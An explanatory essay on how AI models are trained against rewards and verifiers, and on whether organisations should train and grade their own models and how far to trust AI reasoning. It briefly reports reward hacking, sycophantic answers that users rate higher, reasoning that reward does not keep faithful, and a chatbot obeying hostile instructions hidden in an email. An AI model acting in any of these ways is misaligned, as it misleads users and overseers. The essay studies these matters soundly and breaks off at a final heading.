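# Outsourcing reasoning to AI, and the case for training and verifying one's own models

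## How is an AI model taught to reason, and who grades it?

People and organisations increasingly ask AI models to reason for them, for example to find the fault in a program, assess a contract or suggest a treatment, and then act on the answer. A few companies train the models that most of them use, and decide during training what counts as a good answer. Some writers and firms argue that individuals, businesses and communities should instead train and grade models themselves, using their own tests of success, and maintain their own ability to judge. Many of the best-known advocates sell the tools for doing so. To assess their argument, readers need to know something about how training works, especially where someone has to decide what is right.

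### Weights and text prediction

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing an answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists models with 14 billion, 32 billion and, at the top end, a trillion weights. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A user who pastes in a handbook or complains about a mistake changes only the text that goes into the calculation.

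Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and its weights are adjusted to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Kimi K2, the trillion-weight model on Lambert's list, was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models as training data. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet at answering questions, and it may well follow a question with more questions.

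Post-training, the second stage, turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on training with one or a few graphics processors, divides it into three parts. The model learns form by imitating example answers, and taste by being tuned towards what people prefer. It learns what Verma calls "judgment" through reinforcement learning against a program that checks its work, though that word may overstate what the model learns.

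### Learning from marked attempts

Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose the training program gives the model this question sixteen times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the sixteen attempts differ. Several list the eight primes and add them up to 77. One includes 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another leaves out 2 and gets 75. A second, very simple program then scores each attempt 1 if its final number is 77 and 0 otherwise.

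That score is the reward, and whatever judges the answer (here, a program that compares two numbers) is the verifier. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, without anyone showing the model how to add primes. It moves on to the next question and returns to this one later.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used sixteen attempts per question to train R1-Zero, a model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pretrained base model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Training ran for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's rate of correct answers on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although the reward depended only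 on the answer and the layout. Lambert credits R1-Zero's successor, R1, and OpenAI's o1 with turning the whole industry towards this method, and adds that the gains carry over to questions that weren't used in training.

The method works only if some attempts succeed. If all sixteen fail, every score is 0 and the training program has no attempt to favour. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who peer-reviewed the DeepSeek work, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the base model must already be a decent guesser, and that training then moves the right answer from among its top guesses to first place. Barber and Denain, who gathered views for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people who build training tasks for a living, report that several want at least one success in every 64 or 128 attempts before they consider a task usable. A task that the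 model always solves is just as useless, because every attempt gets the same score.

Kambhampati's second point is that the checking program reads only the final number. An attempt that reaches the right answer earns a 1 even if it wandered off along the way or two mistakes cancelled out, and training reinforces all of its text, including the detours. So R1-Zero learned to write the kind of text that tends to end in a right answer. The reward gave no information about whether that text is a faithful account of how the model got there.

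### What can serve as a verifier

The simplest exact verifier compares a number with an answer key. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. Lambert's example is a function for the Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Any program that passes is accepted, so an exact verifier can be used even when a problem has many correct solutions, as long as it reliably recognises them. The strictest exact verifier is a proof checker, which confirms every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a correct final answer is not enough. Models now produce such proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours.

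Exact verifiers exist for only a limited range of tasks, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the approach is only as useful as the ground truth available to check against. Even in programming, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions pass the unit tests, but the tests don't measure which ones are better engineered.

Where no exact test exists, developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or, far more often in training, another model applies to each attempt. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, developers trained a model to predict what a computer system will show after a given action. A second model marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score of up to 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25, and the developers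 combine the two scores, giving the rubric nine times the weight. Most of the grade is therefore another model's opinion. The program's check is there to limit reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the makers wanted. Such a check helps because a rubric, however explicit its criteria, is still a stand-in for what people want, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

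A reward model is a separate model trained on people's preferences instead of written criteria. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Lambert gives a request to explain opportunity cost as an example that calls for a reward model, because clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no answer key. Anthropic says in its system card that it engages workers through data platforms to select preferred answers.

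An AI model can also do this judging in place of people. To build the reward model that scored R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers and had its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, choose the better answer in each pair. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers assigned at random, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear margin. DeepSeek graded mathematics and code by fixed rules instead. It used the preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in R1's final stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

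### Where people decide

Before a model can be trained this way, someone has to choose the tasks. Barber and Denain describe a growing trade in environments, which are sets of tasks packaged with the tools and verifier a model needs to practise them. One environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental site, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates. Specialist start-ups, data vendors, the AI companies' own staff, and software firms that know their own products write the tasks. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies most want tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable, which suggests that models get less practice at valuable work that can't be quantified.

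People also choose the verifier, as DeepSeek did when it decided not to use learned judges for mathematics, and they decide which behaviour to encourage or penalise beyond getting the answer right. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its working, so for R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek's own tests showed that this made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but the company kept the reward because people find the result easier to read. That trade seems sensible, but it was a judgement made by a few engineers, and it affects everyone who uses R1.

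With a rented model, these choices belong to the provider, the company that trains the model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it returns. Organisations can apply to buy Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's full set of safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic decides which of them qualify. Most details of how the model was made remain private. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

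Providers publish some of the standards they train their models towards. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains who writes it. Any employee may propose changes, dozens have contributed text, a group drawn from several departments approves the result, and public feedback has led to many revisions. Some of the Spec's rules are fixed, while others, such as those on tone, are defaults that a customer can override with an instruction. A customer who rents a model therefore has some say in how it behaves, within limits the provider sets. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, so the document shows what OpenAI is aiming for but only roughly what a model will do.

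An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and train further, subject to its licence. Its developer made all the same choices before releasing it, but anyone who downloads it can change the outcome by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples or tasks). They often cannot see what the developer chose. Lambert tabulates 26 reports on reasoning models from 2025. Of these, 24 came with open weights, but only ten of those 24 also came with all or most of the training data. DeepSeek R1 is among the other 14.

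Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* criticises this arrangement. The company writes that the values of AI are "decided in a handful of places", and that each AI company uses its last flagship model to generate training data and rewards for the next, so each model resembles its predecessor. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, so it has an interest in making this argument, but there is evidence for part of it. DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred answers used to train R1's helpfulness grader, and Anthropic trains on text from other models, though it does not say which ones. It is harder to establish whether every company works this way, because most publish little.

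### Three things a person can hand over

"Letting AI do the reasoning" runs together three different things: producing an answer, judging the answer, and deciding what a good answer is.

A housing association with four hundred repair requests and money for half of them can ask a model to rank them. A surveyor or a second model should then check whether the ranking is sound. That check requires a standard that settles, for example, whether damp in a child's bedroom comes before a broken lift, and whether a tenant who has waited a year moves up. If the association never sets one, the model will still produce a ranking, but it will depend on habits left by post-training, which come from rubrics and preferences that other people chose for other purposes.

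In arithmetic the third item hardly exists, because everyone already agrees that the sum should be correct. OpenAI similarly says that mathematics has objective criteria of success, whereas what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" depends on context and on value-laden decisions that intelligence alone does not settle. Most of the work that people bring to a model falls between the two, with some parts that a program could check and others that depend on what somebody wants.

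In practice, answering, marking and deciding what good means can also be handed over separately. An association that writes its own rubric and pays for a rented model to apply it still decides what good means but has handed over the marking. A manager who asks a model for a list and sends out the plumbers has handed over all three. A group that trains an open-weight model against its own tests leaves the answers to the model and the marking to a verifier it built or chose, but it still decides what good means, at least for the tasks it trained on. On other tasks, the weights still largely reflect the original developer's choices.

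## Why train and grade one's own model?

A group that trains its own model takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, so it needs a good reason. Advocates have different purposes, but most of their arguments draw on the same five premises:

1. Whoever sets the reward shapes what a model is good at and which answers it favours.
2. People who rent a model cannot inspect that choice.
3. Much of the knowledge and many of the values by which answers should be judged are local and hard to write down.
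4. Groups can build adequate verifiers at a cost they can bear.
5. Building them keeps a group's own judgment alive.

The first premise is close to a plain description of reinforcement learning. The second mostly holds for the rented models of 2026, although providers publish some of their standards. Most of the dispute is about the other three.

A group that accepts only some of the premises should do something other than train a model. If providers shape their models out of sight but the standard for a good answer is the same everywhere, the remedy is disclosure, because one model whose training outsiders could inspect would serve everybody. If standards are local but the group can't build a decent verifier, training would teach the model the verifier's mistakes, and the group would do better to have people mark the answers. If every premise except the last holds, a firm may get a model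 that suits it while its staff forget how to do the work. The last premise could also be true alone. A hospital department that argues for a month about what makes a good discharge letter has probably sharpened its judgment, even if it never trains a model.

Even together, these five arguments don't quite show that a group should train its own model. They give the group reason to set its own standards, but it could apply those standards by testing several rented models and picking the best, or by writing better instructions. The case for training also assumes that these cheaper measures aren't good enough, and advocates don't always argue for that assumption.

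### Keeping a firm's know-how

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the commercial argument in a personal blog post, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (June 2026). He worries that AI models will absorb what a firm's people know and make it available to everyone, including competitors. He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while their GDP figures looked fine.

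The proposed remedy is a learning loop that the firm owns. The firm writes private evaluations to check whether a model is getting better at what matters to the business. It also builds private training environments from records of its own work and keeps a knowledge base that people can query. Better work then yields better training material, and Nadella expects firms that start early to gain a lead that is hard to copy.

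Nadella also proposes testing whether a firm controls its loop by asking if it could swap out the general model underneath without losing the "company veteran" expertise built on top. The essay doesn't mention that fine-tuning changes the weights of one particular model, so a firm that drops the model loses those changes. The firm keeps its test tasks, verifiers, work records and documents, and can use them to choose and train a successor. A firm that wants to pass the test should therefore build those first and expect to retrain at every swap, which makes training a recurring cost. Nadella had put the weights first at Davos in January 2026, where, according to TeamDay's *Satya Nadella at Davos*, he argued that a firm has no sovereignty if it can't embed its tacit knowledge in weights it controls.

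Nadella's second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", followed on 12 July. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* traces the idea to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow's paradox, buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Nadella argues that with AI, it is the buyer who gives knowledge away. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his argument that a firm pays for tokens and also hands over its prompts, the records of its tools and above all its corrections, each of which captures something an expert knew and the model got wrong. Whether a provider learns from this material depends on its terms and on whether it keeps to them. If it doesn't learn from it, Nadella's concern mostly disappears, but the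 June argument still holds, because a firm that throws its corrections away learns nothing from them either.

Nadella says that people's knowledge only becomes more valuable as a firm's AI capability grows, and that "you can never offload your learning". The essay gives no evidence for this, and the loop is meant to move staff's accumulated judgment into a system that the firm owns, so a firm could pass the swap test even after its last veteran had retired. Thinking Machines has a better example of people keeping their judgment. In 2014 Toyota brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated lines, and Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that mastering a machine takes the knowledge and skill to teach it. But Toyota's craftsmen kept that skill by doing the work, and writing tests for a model may or may not have the same effect.

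### Knowledge that stays local

The epistemic version of the argument is about where knowledge is, regardless of who profits from it. Thinking Machines gives the examples of a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging the shelves. Both pursue several goals at once and adjust as they see results, and neither could write down everything they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

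In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that a planning board would need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which only the people on the spot have. Thinking Machines concludes that an AI company trying to gather everyone's knowledge into one model faces the same difficulty, and that AI must be as widely distributed as the knowledge is.

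Thinking Machines exempts chess and mathematics from its argument, which would otherwise be plainly false. The strongest chess engines learn purely by playing themselves, and AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. The company says this is because the goal in both fields is fixed and expressible, and neither contains hidden knowledge, since the whole board is in view. Other tasks become exempt whenever someone finds a way to state their goals exactly. In mathematics, the exemption covers proving a given theorem, but choosing which theorem is worth proving may still call for the sort of judgment the company has in mind.

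The exempt fields also have exact verifiers, so two of the premises conflict. The harder a standard is to write down, the more reason there is to leave it with the people who hold it, but the harder it is to build a verifier for it. For example, a shopkeeper who can't say what makes a good window display can't easily write a rubric for one.

People can often recognise what they can't describe. The shopkeeper can pick the better of two displays, and a reward model can learn from a few thousand such choices. But then a usable imitation of the shopkeeper's taste is stored in a file that somebody could copy to head office. Nadella's concern that a firm could lose its know-how to a model assumes that a model can extract it, whereas Thinking Machines doubts that anyone can gather such knowledge centrally. The two positions are compatible only if knowledge keeps changing, as Thinking Machines says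 it does, so that a copy made in June misses what the shop learned in July. In that case, it matters most who receives the corrections each month, and a provider with many customers could be well placed to receive them.

### Does Hayek's argument carry over?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think AI undermines Hayek's argument. Their model, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its cafés. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Each puts in more if the later bargain over profits will reward it. Ownership matters because it determines what each could produce if the others walked away.

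Two numbers decide the outcome. The first, λ, is the factor by which effort pays off more when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the payoff from working with headquarters that a manager could realise alone. Under their bargaining rule, a manager's incentive includes one-sixth of the extra output that effort would bring in partnership with headquarters, and half of what it would bring alone. Central ownership multiplies the partnership part by λ but removes the other, because a manager without a café produces nothing. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

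λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' incentive is always at least as strong under central ownership, so meeting this condition is enough for centralisation to be the better choice. Coordination has to multiply the payoff by more than 2.5 if α is 0.5, while any gain is enough if α is 0.

Hayek's world is a version of the model in which only the manager can hold the local knowledge. A café is useless without its manager there, so central ownership weakens the managers' incentives and gains nothing in return. AI, the economists argue, turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and the original condition applies again. AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. If it can handle only K out of N similar cafés, the condition becomes

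λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold drops from about 2.4 to 1.2 when headquarters handles all of the cafés instead of half.

Their historical evidence counts against using the shopkeeper as an example. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out samples. Walmart's central managers, not its store managers, decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses fell from about half of American retail sales and employment to about a third.

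Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI systems handle common situations better than rare ones, that people still read faces and voices better than AI does, and that predictions of what people want are weakest where tastes are unusual. They expect these limits to shrink, but they are writing about AI that can do all human cognitive work, so their conclusion is less secure for weaker systems. Greater processing capacity also answers only part of Hayek's argument. As Minton points out in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, Hayek was concerned more with the kind of knowledge than with its volume, and some of it comes to light only when people act. Computing alone can't reveal how customers will respond to a display that nobody has tried. But a chain with a thousand shops can try more displays than a single shopkeeper. And as a reader commented on the Cosmos Institute's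 blog, arguments against a fully planned economy don't rule out one far more centralised than today's.

Avi Goldfarb, another economist, replies that the transfer can run the other way. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb observes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that used to require a large company. This seems right, but it supports wide access to capable models more than it supports training one's own. Goldfarb's examples include small sellers on Amazon and Shopify, who make their own business decisions with tools the platforms provide.

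Hayek's account of prices applies least well to separately trained models. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin. Prices coordinate these scattered decisions by passing on the one fact that everyone needs, which is that tin has become scarcer. Separately trained models have no such signal. If a thousand clinics each train a model on their own cases, what one clinic learns from a mistake stays in its own model's weights unless somebody shares it, and Nadella's version of the argument gives firms a reason not to share. Competition partly makes up for this, since a firm with a better model can undercut its rivals. Still, Thinking Machines adopts Hayek's point about local knowledge without offering a replacement for prices as a way to coordinate local decisions.

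Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the people with the relevant knowledge. A shopkeeper who rents a model and reads its suggestions still makes the decision herself, so she already meets that condition. Hayek's work is therefore a good argument for setting one's own standards and keeping the final say, but whether those standards must also be trained into the model's weights is a separate question.

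### Who sets the values

The premise about local standards covers values as well as knowledge, and the economists' model weakens it less on values, because knowing what somebody wants doesn't confer the right to decide for them. A housing association might object to a provider ranking its repairs even if the provider could predict the association's ranking exactly, because the association answers to the tenants and may want to change its mind.

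Thinking Machines warns that a single place where AI gets its values, "however well run, becomes a locus of power to be captured". An owner, government or intruder who gained control of it could change the habits of every copy of the AI at once. Drawing on Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, the company also argues that governments and corporations have a reason to care what people want because they depend on people's work, and that AI that did most valuable work without people would weaken that reason. The company would prefer many AIs, developed in different places, that disagree and learn from one another.

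Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share some of this concern, warning that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power and can weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. Anyone persuaded by their model has more reason to worry about the political effects, because if local knowledge stops protecting local control, only laws and deliberate choices will be left to protect it.

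Letting many firms make the choice still doesn't give a say to everyone it affects. Thinking Machines says that a model shaped in one place encodes its owner's values and not those of its users. Likewise, a bank's model encodes the bank's values and not its customers'. Wider control also gives more people the power to do harm, as Thinking Machines admits. Goldfarb lists cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons among the risks.

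Thinking Machines does argue that instructions are not enough. It says that a prompt changes a model's surface properties but not its deeper habits, though it gives no measurements to support this. It also says that a central model would be an easy target for attackers if any prompt could alter its core behaviour. For this second point it cites the writer Gwern Branwen, whose proposal is the most radical of the three.

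### A model of one person

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes replacing the assistant that serves everybody with a model that imitates one person's values, preferences and personality, and does that person's work to a higher standard. The model should amplify its user rather than replace them, serve only that person's ends, and help them develop ideals worth imitating.

The main technique is online learning, which means training that continues while the model is in use. Correcting an ordinary chatbot doesn't change its weights, so Gwern would use an older method called dynamic evaluation, which in effect continues pretraining indefinitely on one person's text. Each new email, note or correction shifts the weights slightly. Mixing in a little ordinary text, at perhaps 5% overhead, is meant to keep the model from losing its general abilities. Calculating the weight changes takes about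 twice as much computing as making a prediction, so the updates roughly triple the computing needed to run the model.

Gwern thinks everyday records don't contain enough information, because people spend most days doing predictable things. The model therefore also asks the user questions when several separately trained versions of it disagree about what the user would want, and it trains on the answers. To find good questions, Gwern already uses a prompt that makes a model write out several possible answers to each candidate question before choosing which question to ask. The user should get many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Thinking Machines is pursuing live conversation by voice and gesture, but Gwern thinks such a project should avoid this, because the model should already be able to make any decision easy enough for quick conversation.

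Gwern also expects a security benefit. A general chatbot isn't trained to represent any one person, so it may follow a hostile instruction hidden in an email. A model trained to be one particular person would read the email much as that person would, rather than obey it. Gwern labels this speculation, and there are no results yet. The planned prototype would be an existing model of under 100 billion weights, trained further on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing.

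Gwern accepts that only the user can judge whether such a model succeeds. That works when the user's preference is the standard, as with the style of an essay. It works less well for questions of fact or reasoning, because a faithful imitation will tend to share the user's blind spots, and the user may then approve its mistakes. The model would extend the user's judgment, but the user would still need some other check on that judgment.

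### The sellers' interest

Thinking Machines says openly that it benefits when customers build on what makes them different. Nolan notes that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment that Nadella recommends, along with the software for switching between models. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) adds that Microsoft had announced its own business models a week before Nadella's June essay, under the same "hill climbing" label that the essay uses for the learning loop. Microsoft told investors on an earnings call that summer that one of its two goals was to help every organisation build its own learning loop. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has accused AI companies of extracting their customers' knowledge, and Palantir sells a platform meant to prevent that. Gwern has no product but recommends founding a start-up with a service that costs more than $1,000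 a month, and warns against running such models at home.

The other side also has interests. The slides for Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's (2025) workshop talk on their chapter list OpenAI as Hitzig's first affiliation, and OpenAI gains when people rent models.

Nadella has an interest in making this argument whether or not it is true, so his endorsement adds little evidence, but his interest doesn't make the argument false. Anyone can check in DeepSeek's own report that the reward shapes the model, regardless of who makes the argument. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha calls Nadella's position an excellent one for the head of Microsoft to hold, and also thinks it is probably right. More caution makes sense for claims that only a seller can vouch for, such as customers' results, and for matters that a seller has reason to leave out.

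Singh, in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, suggests asking which parts of Nadella's argument would still hold if someone else made it. The advice to write private evaluations would, since a firm can follow it without buying anything from Microsoft. The swap test would too, but Nadella applies it to the model, and a neutral adviser would also apply it to the cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* describes Microsoft as trying to keep businesses tied to its Azure cloud and its tools. A firm that can replace its model in an afternoon but can't move its tests, records and training environments to another cloud has only changed which company it depends on.

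## When is it reasonable to trust reasoning one cannot check?

Philosophers who study expertise mostly regard relying on somebody else's reasoning as unavoidable and often sensible, whereas the case for training one's own model treats it as a weakness. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) opens by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them but not all, because there are too many and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

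Epistemic dependence means believing something because someone else has reasons for it, without having examined those reasons. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient can't read the trace and might not follow an explanation of it. But she has reasons to think the cardiologist has looked into it properly, and Hardwig argues that these make her belief rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which seems absurd. A patient who insisted on diagnosing herself would replace a good opinion with a worse one, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. She can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then she depends on them too.

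Experts also rely on reasoning they can't check. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them couldn't have explained how a given number in the paper was obtained. The experimenters couldn't have revised the theory that the result bore on, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knew the result.

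Hardwig requires a chain of deference to end with somebody who has the evidence, a condition that matters more for AI than it did for physicists. When a model recommends a treatment, it may be reproducing the result of a clinical trial, or there may be no evidence behind the recommendation. Training often rewards a right answer however the model reached it, so the answer alone doesn't show that anything like an inquiry took place.

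Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. When the best experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend judgment or admit to choosing on grounds that aren't rational.

### What a layperson can go on

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson facing two disagreeing experts can often find evidence for trusting one over the other. He lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. Some of these apply to AI much better than others.

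Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. Someone who can't answer a question can sometimes check an expert's answer later, because many questions become easier with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Likewise, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can tell when it is running again. An expert who keeps getting such things right, when many answers were possible, is probably not guessing.

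Track records are a good way to judge AI because a model can be tested on many cases quickly. A clinic can run a model on several hundred old cases with known outcomes in an afternoon, a test too long to ask of a cardiologist. If the model gets all of 100 randomly chosen cases right, the clinic can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 3%. This is only weak evidence about other kinds of case, or about a later version of the model. The answers may also have been in the model's training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, and flagged 27.1% as probably leaked because all three models were right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the best model's error score rose from 0.161 to 0.212, on a scale where always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Removing questions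 that the models got right would raise their error scores even if nothing had leaked, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the leak. A clinic can largely avoid the problem by using cases it has never published.

Arguments are a weaker guide to whether to trust a language model than to whether to trust a human expert. Goldman distinguishes following an argument from judging the performance of the person who gives it. A juror who can't follow the chemistry may still notice that one witness answers every objection and the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that polish and speed are poor signs of expertise, since people can be coached in both. Language models produce polished text easily, and developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (Marinov, 2026) cites two experiments,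 with 1,604 participants in all, in which people rated flattering answers as better and trusted the model more for giving them. A fluent defence is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. An argument whose steps the reader can follow, such as a rent calculation, is as useful from a model as from a person.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for a model is a score on a public test. But a medical licence is evidence of more than exam performance, because people who can pass the exam can usually also take a history and notice when a patient is leaving something out. These abilities may not go together in a model, so its score is best read as a track record on somebody else's questions.

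AI providers earn money from their models, and financial interests can bias conclusions. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Models could be biased in a similar way if providers reward answers that keep customers coming back. Comparing models from two providers may not expose this bias, because both providers have the same interest. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, since the experts they would ask for a second opinion share it.

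*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that assessing the experts reliably gives a novice a better-justified judgment. That worry seems fair for a juror, who, as Goldman concedes, can't collect the witnesses' records. It applies less to someone who can test a model at will.

### Can an AI be an authority?

Some philosophers doubt that a machine is the kind of thing one can defer to. Marinov summarises the main positions. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that accuracy isn't enough, because full expertise takes understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They grant AI partial expertise, and think a person and an AI working together might sometimes qualify as an authority. Majszak and Sartori reply that, despite the differences between people and machines, a system reliable enough in its field can deserve the trust people give an expert. Hauswald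 takes the middle view that a language model doesn't believe its output or mean to pass it on, as someone giving testimony does, but can still play a similar role for users who have good indications that it gets things right.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, sides with the sceptics, arguing that models reliably transmit information people have already justified but can't themselves justify it by reflection. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set aside whether AI has justified beliefs. They would base trust on a system's demonstrated competence, whether others can test and refute its output, and conduct such as honesty about uncertainty. They work at Google, which gains if people conclude that AI can earn trust, although these conditions are fairly demanding.

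The disagreement makes little practical difference when a case resembles those already tested. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet needs to know how often recommendations like this one are right, and once she knows that rate, learning that the recommender also understands pharmacology doesn't change it. Understanding matters when her case is unlike those in the record. A doctor who knows why a drug works may recognise a patient for whom it won't, whereas a model's good record on ordinary patients doesn't show how it will handle an unusual one. So the sceptics have good reason to limit trust to the kinds of cases that someone has tested, but not to withhold it in those cases.

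Hila's claim that models only pass on what people had already justified looks wrong now that models solve open mathematical problems. Hila also fears that people who get reliable answers will stop trying to understand them. That fear is about people's habits, so it could be justified however much or little the models understand.

### What agreement is worth

Hauswald extends Goldman's problem to a user whose two apparently reliable AI systems disagree. It is natural to ask a third and go with the majority, but that may help very little. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. More generally, if X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement is further evidence for H only when

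P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A blind follower Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y needn't be wholly independent of X but must have some chance of noticing when X is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that agreement without independence isn't always worthless. It might count, for example, if the followers chose their guru after comparing several, since their choice would be some evidence that he is good.

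The benefit of consulting several advisers depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the second and third advisers add nothing. The majority can also be less reliable than a single adviser. If exactly two advisers are wrong on 15% of questions, each pair equally often, and all three are right on the rest, each adviser is still right 90% of the time but the majority is right only 85% of the time.

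When three advisers who are each right 90% of the time all agree, they are right about 99.9% of the time if their errors are independent (0.729 out of 0.730) and 90% of the time if their errors coincide. A user with one question can't tell which case applies, because the unanimous answer looks the same in both.

Real cases fall in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models accept the same false statement. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false statements, the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a share

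p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false statements and a second accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. The worst case is 5%, where the first model accepts every false statement that the second accepts and so never catches the second's errors.

### How far models make the same mistakes

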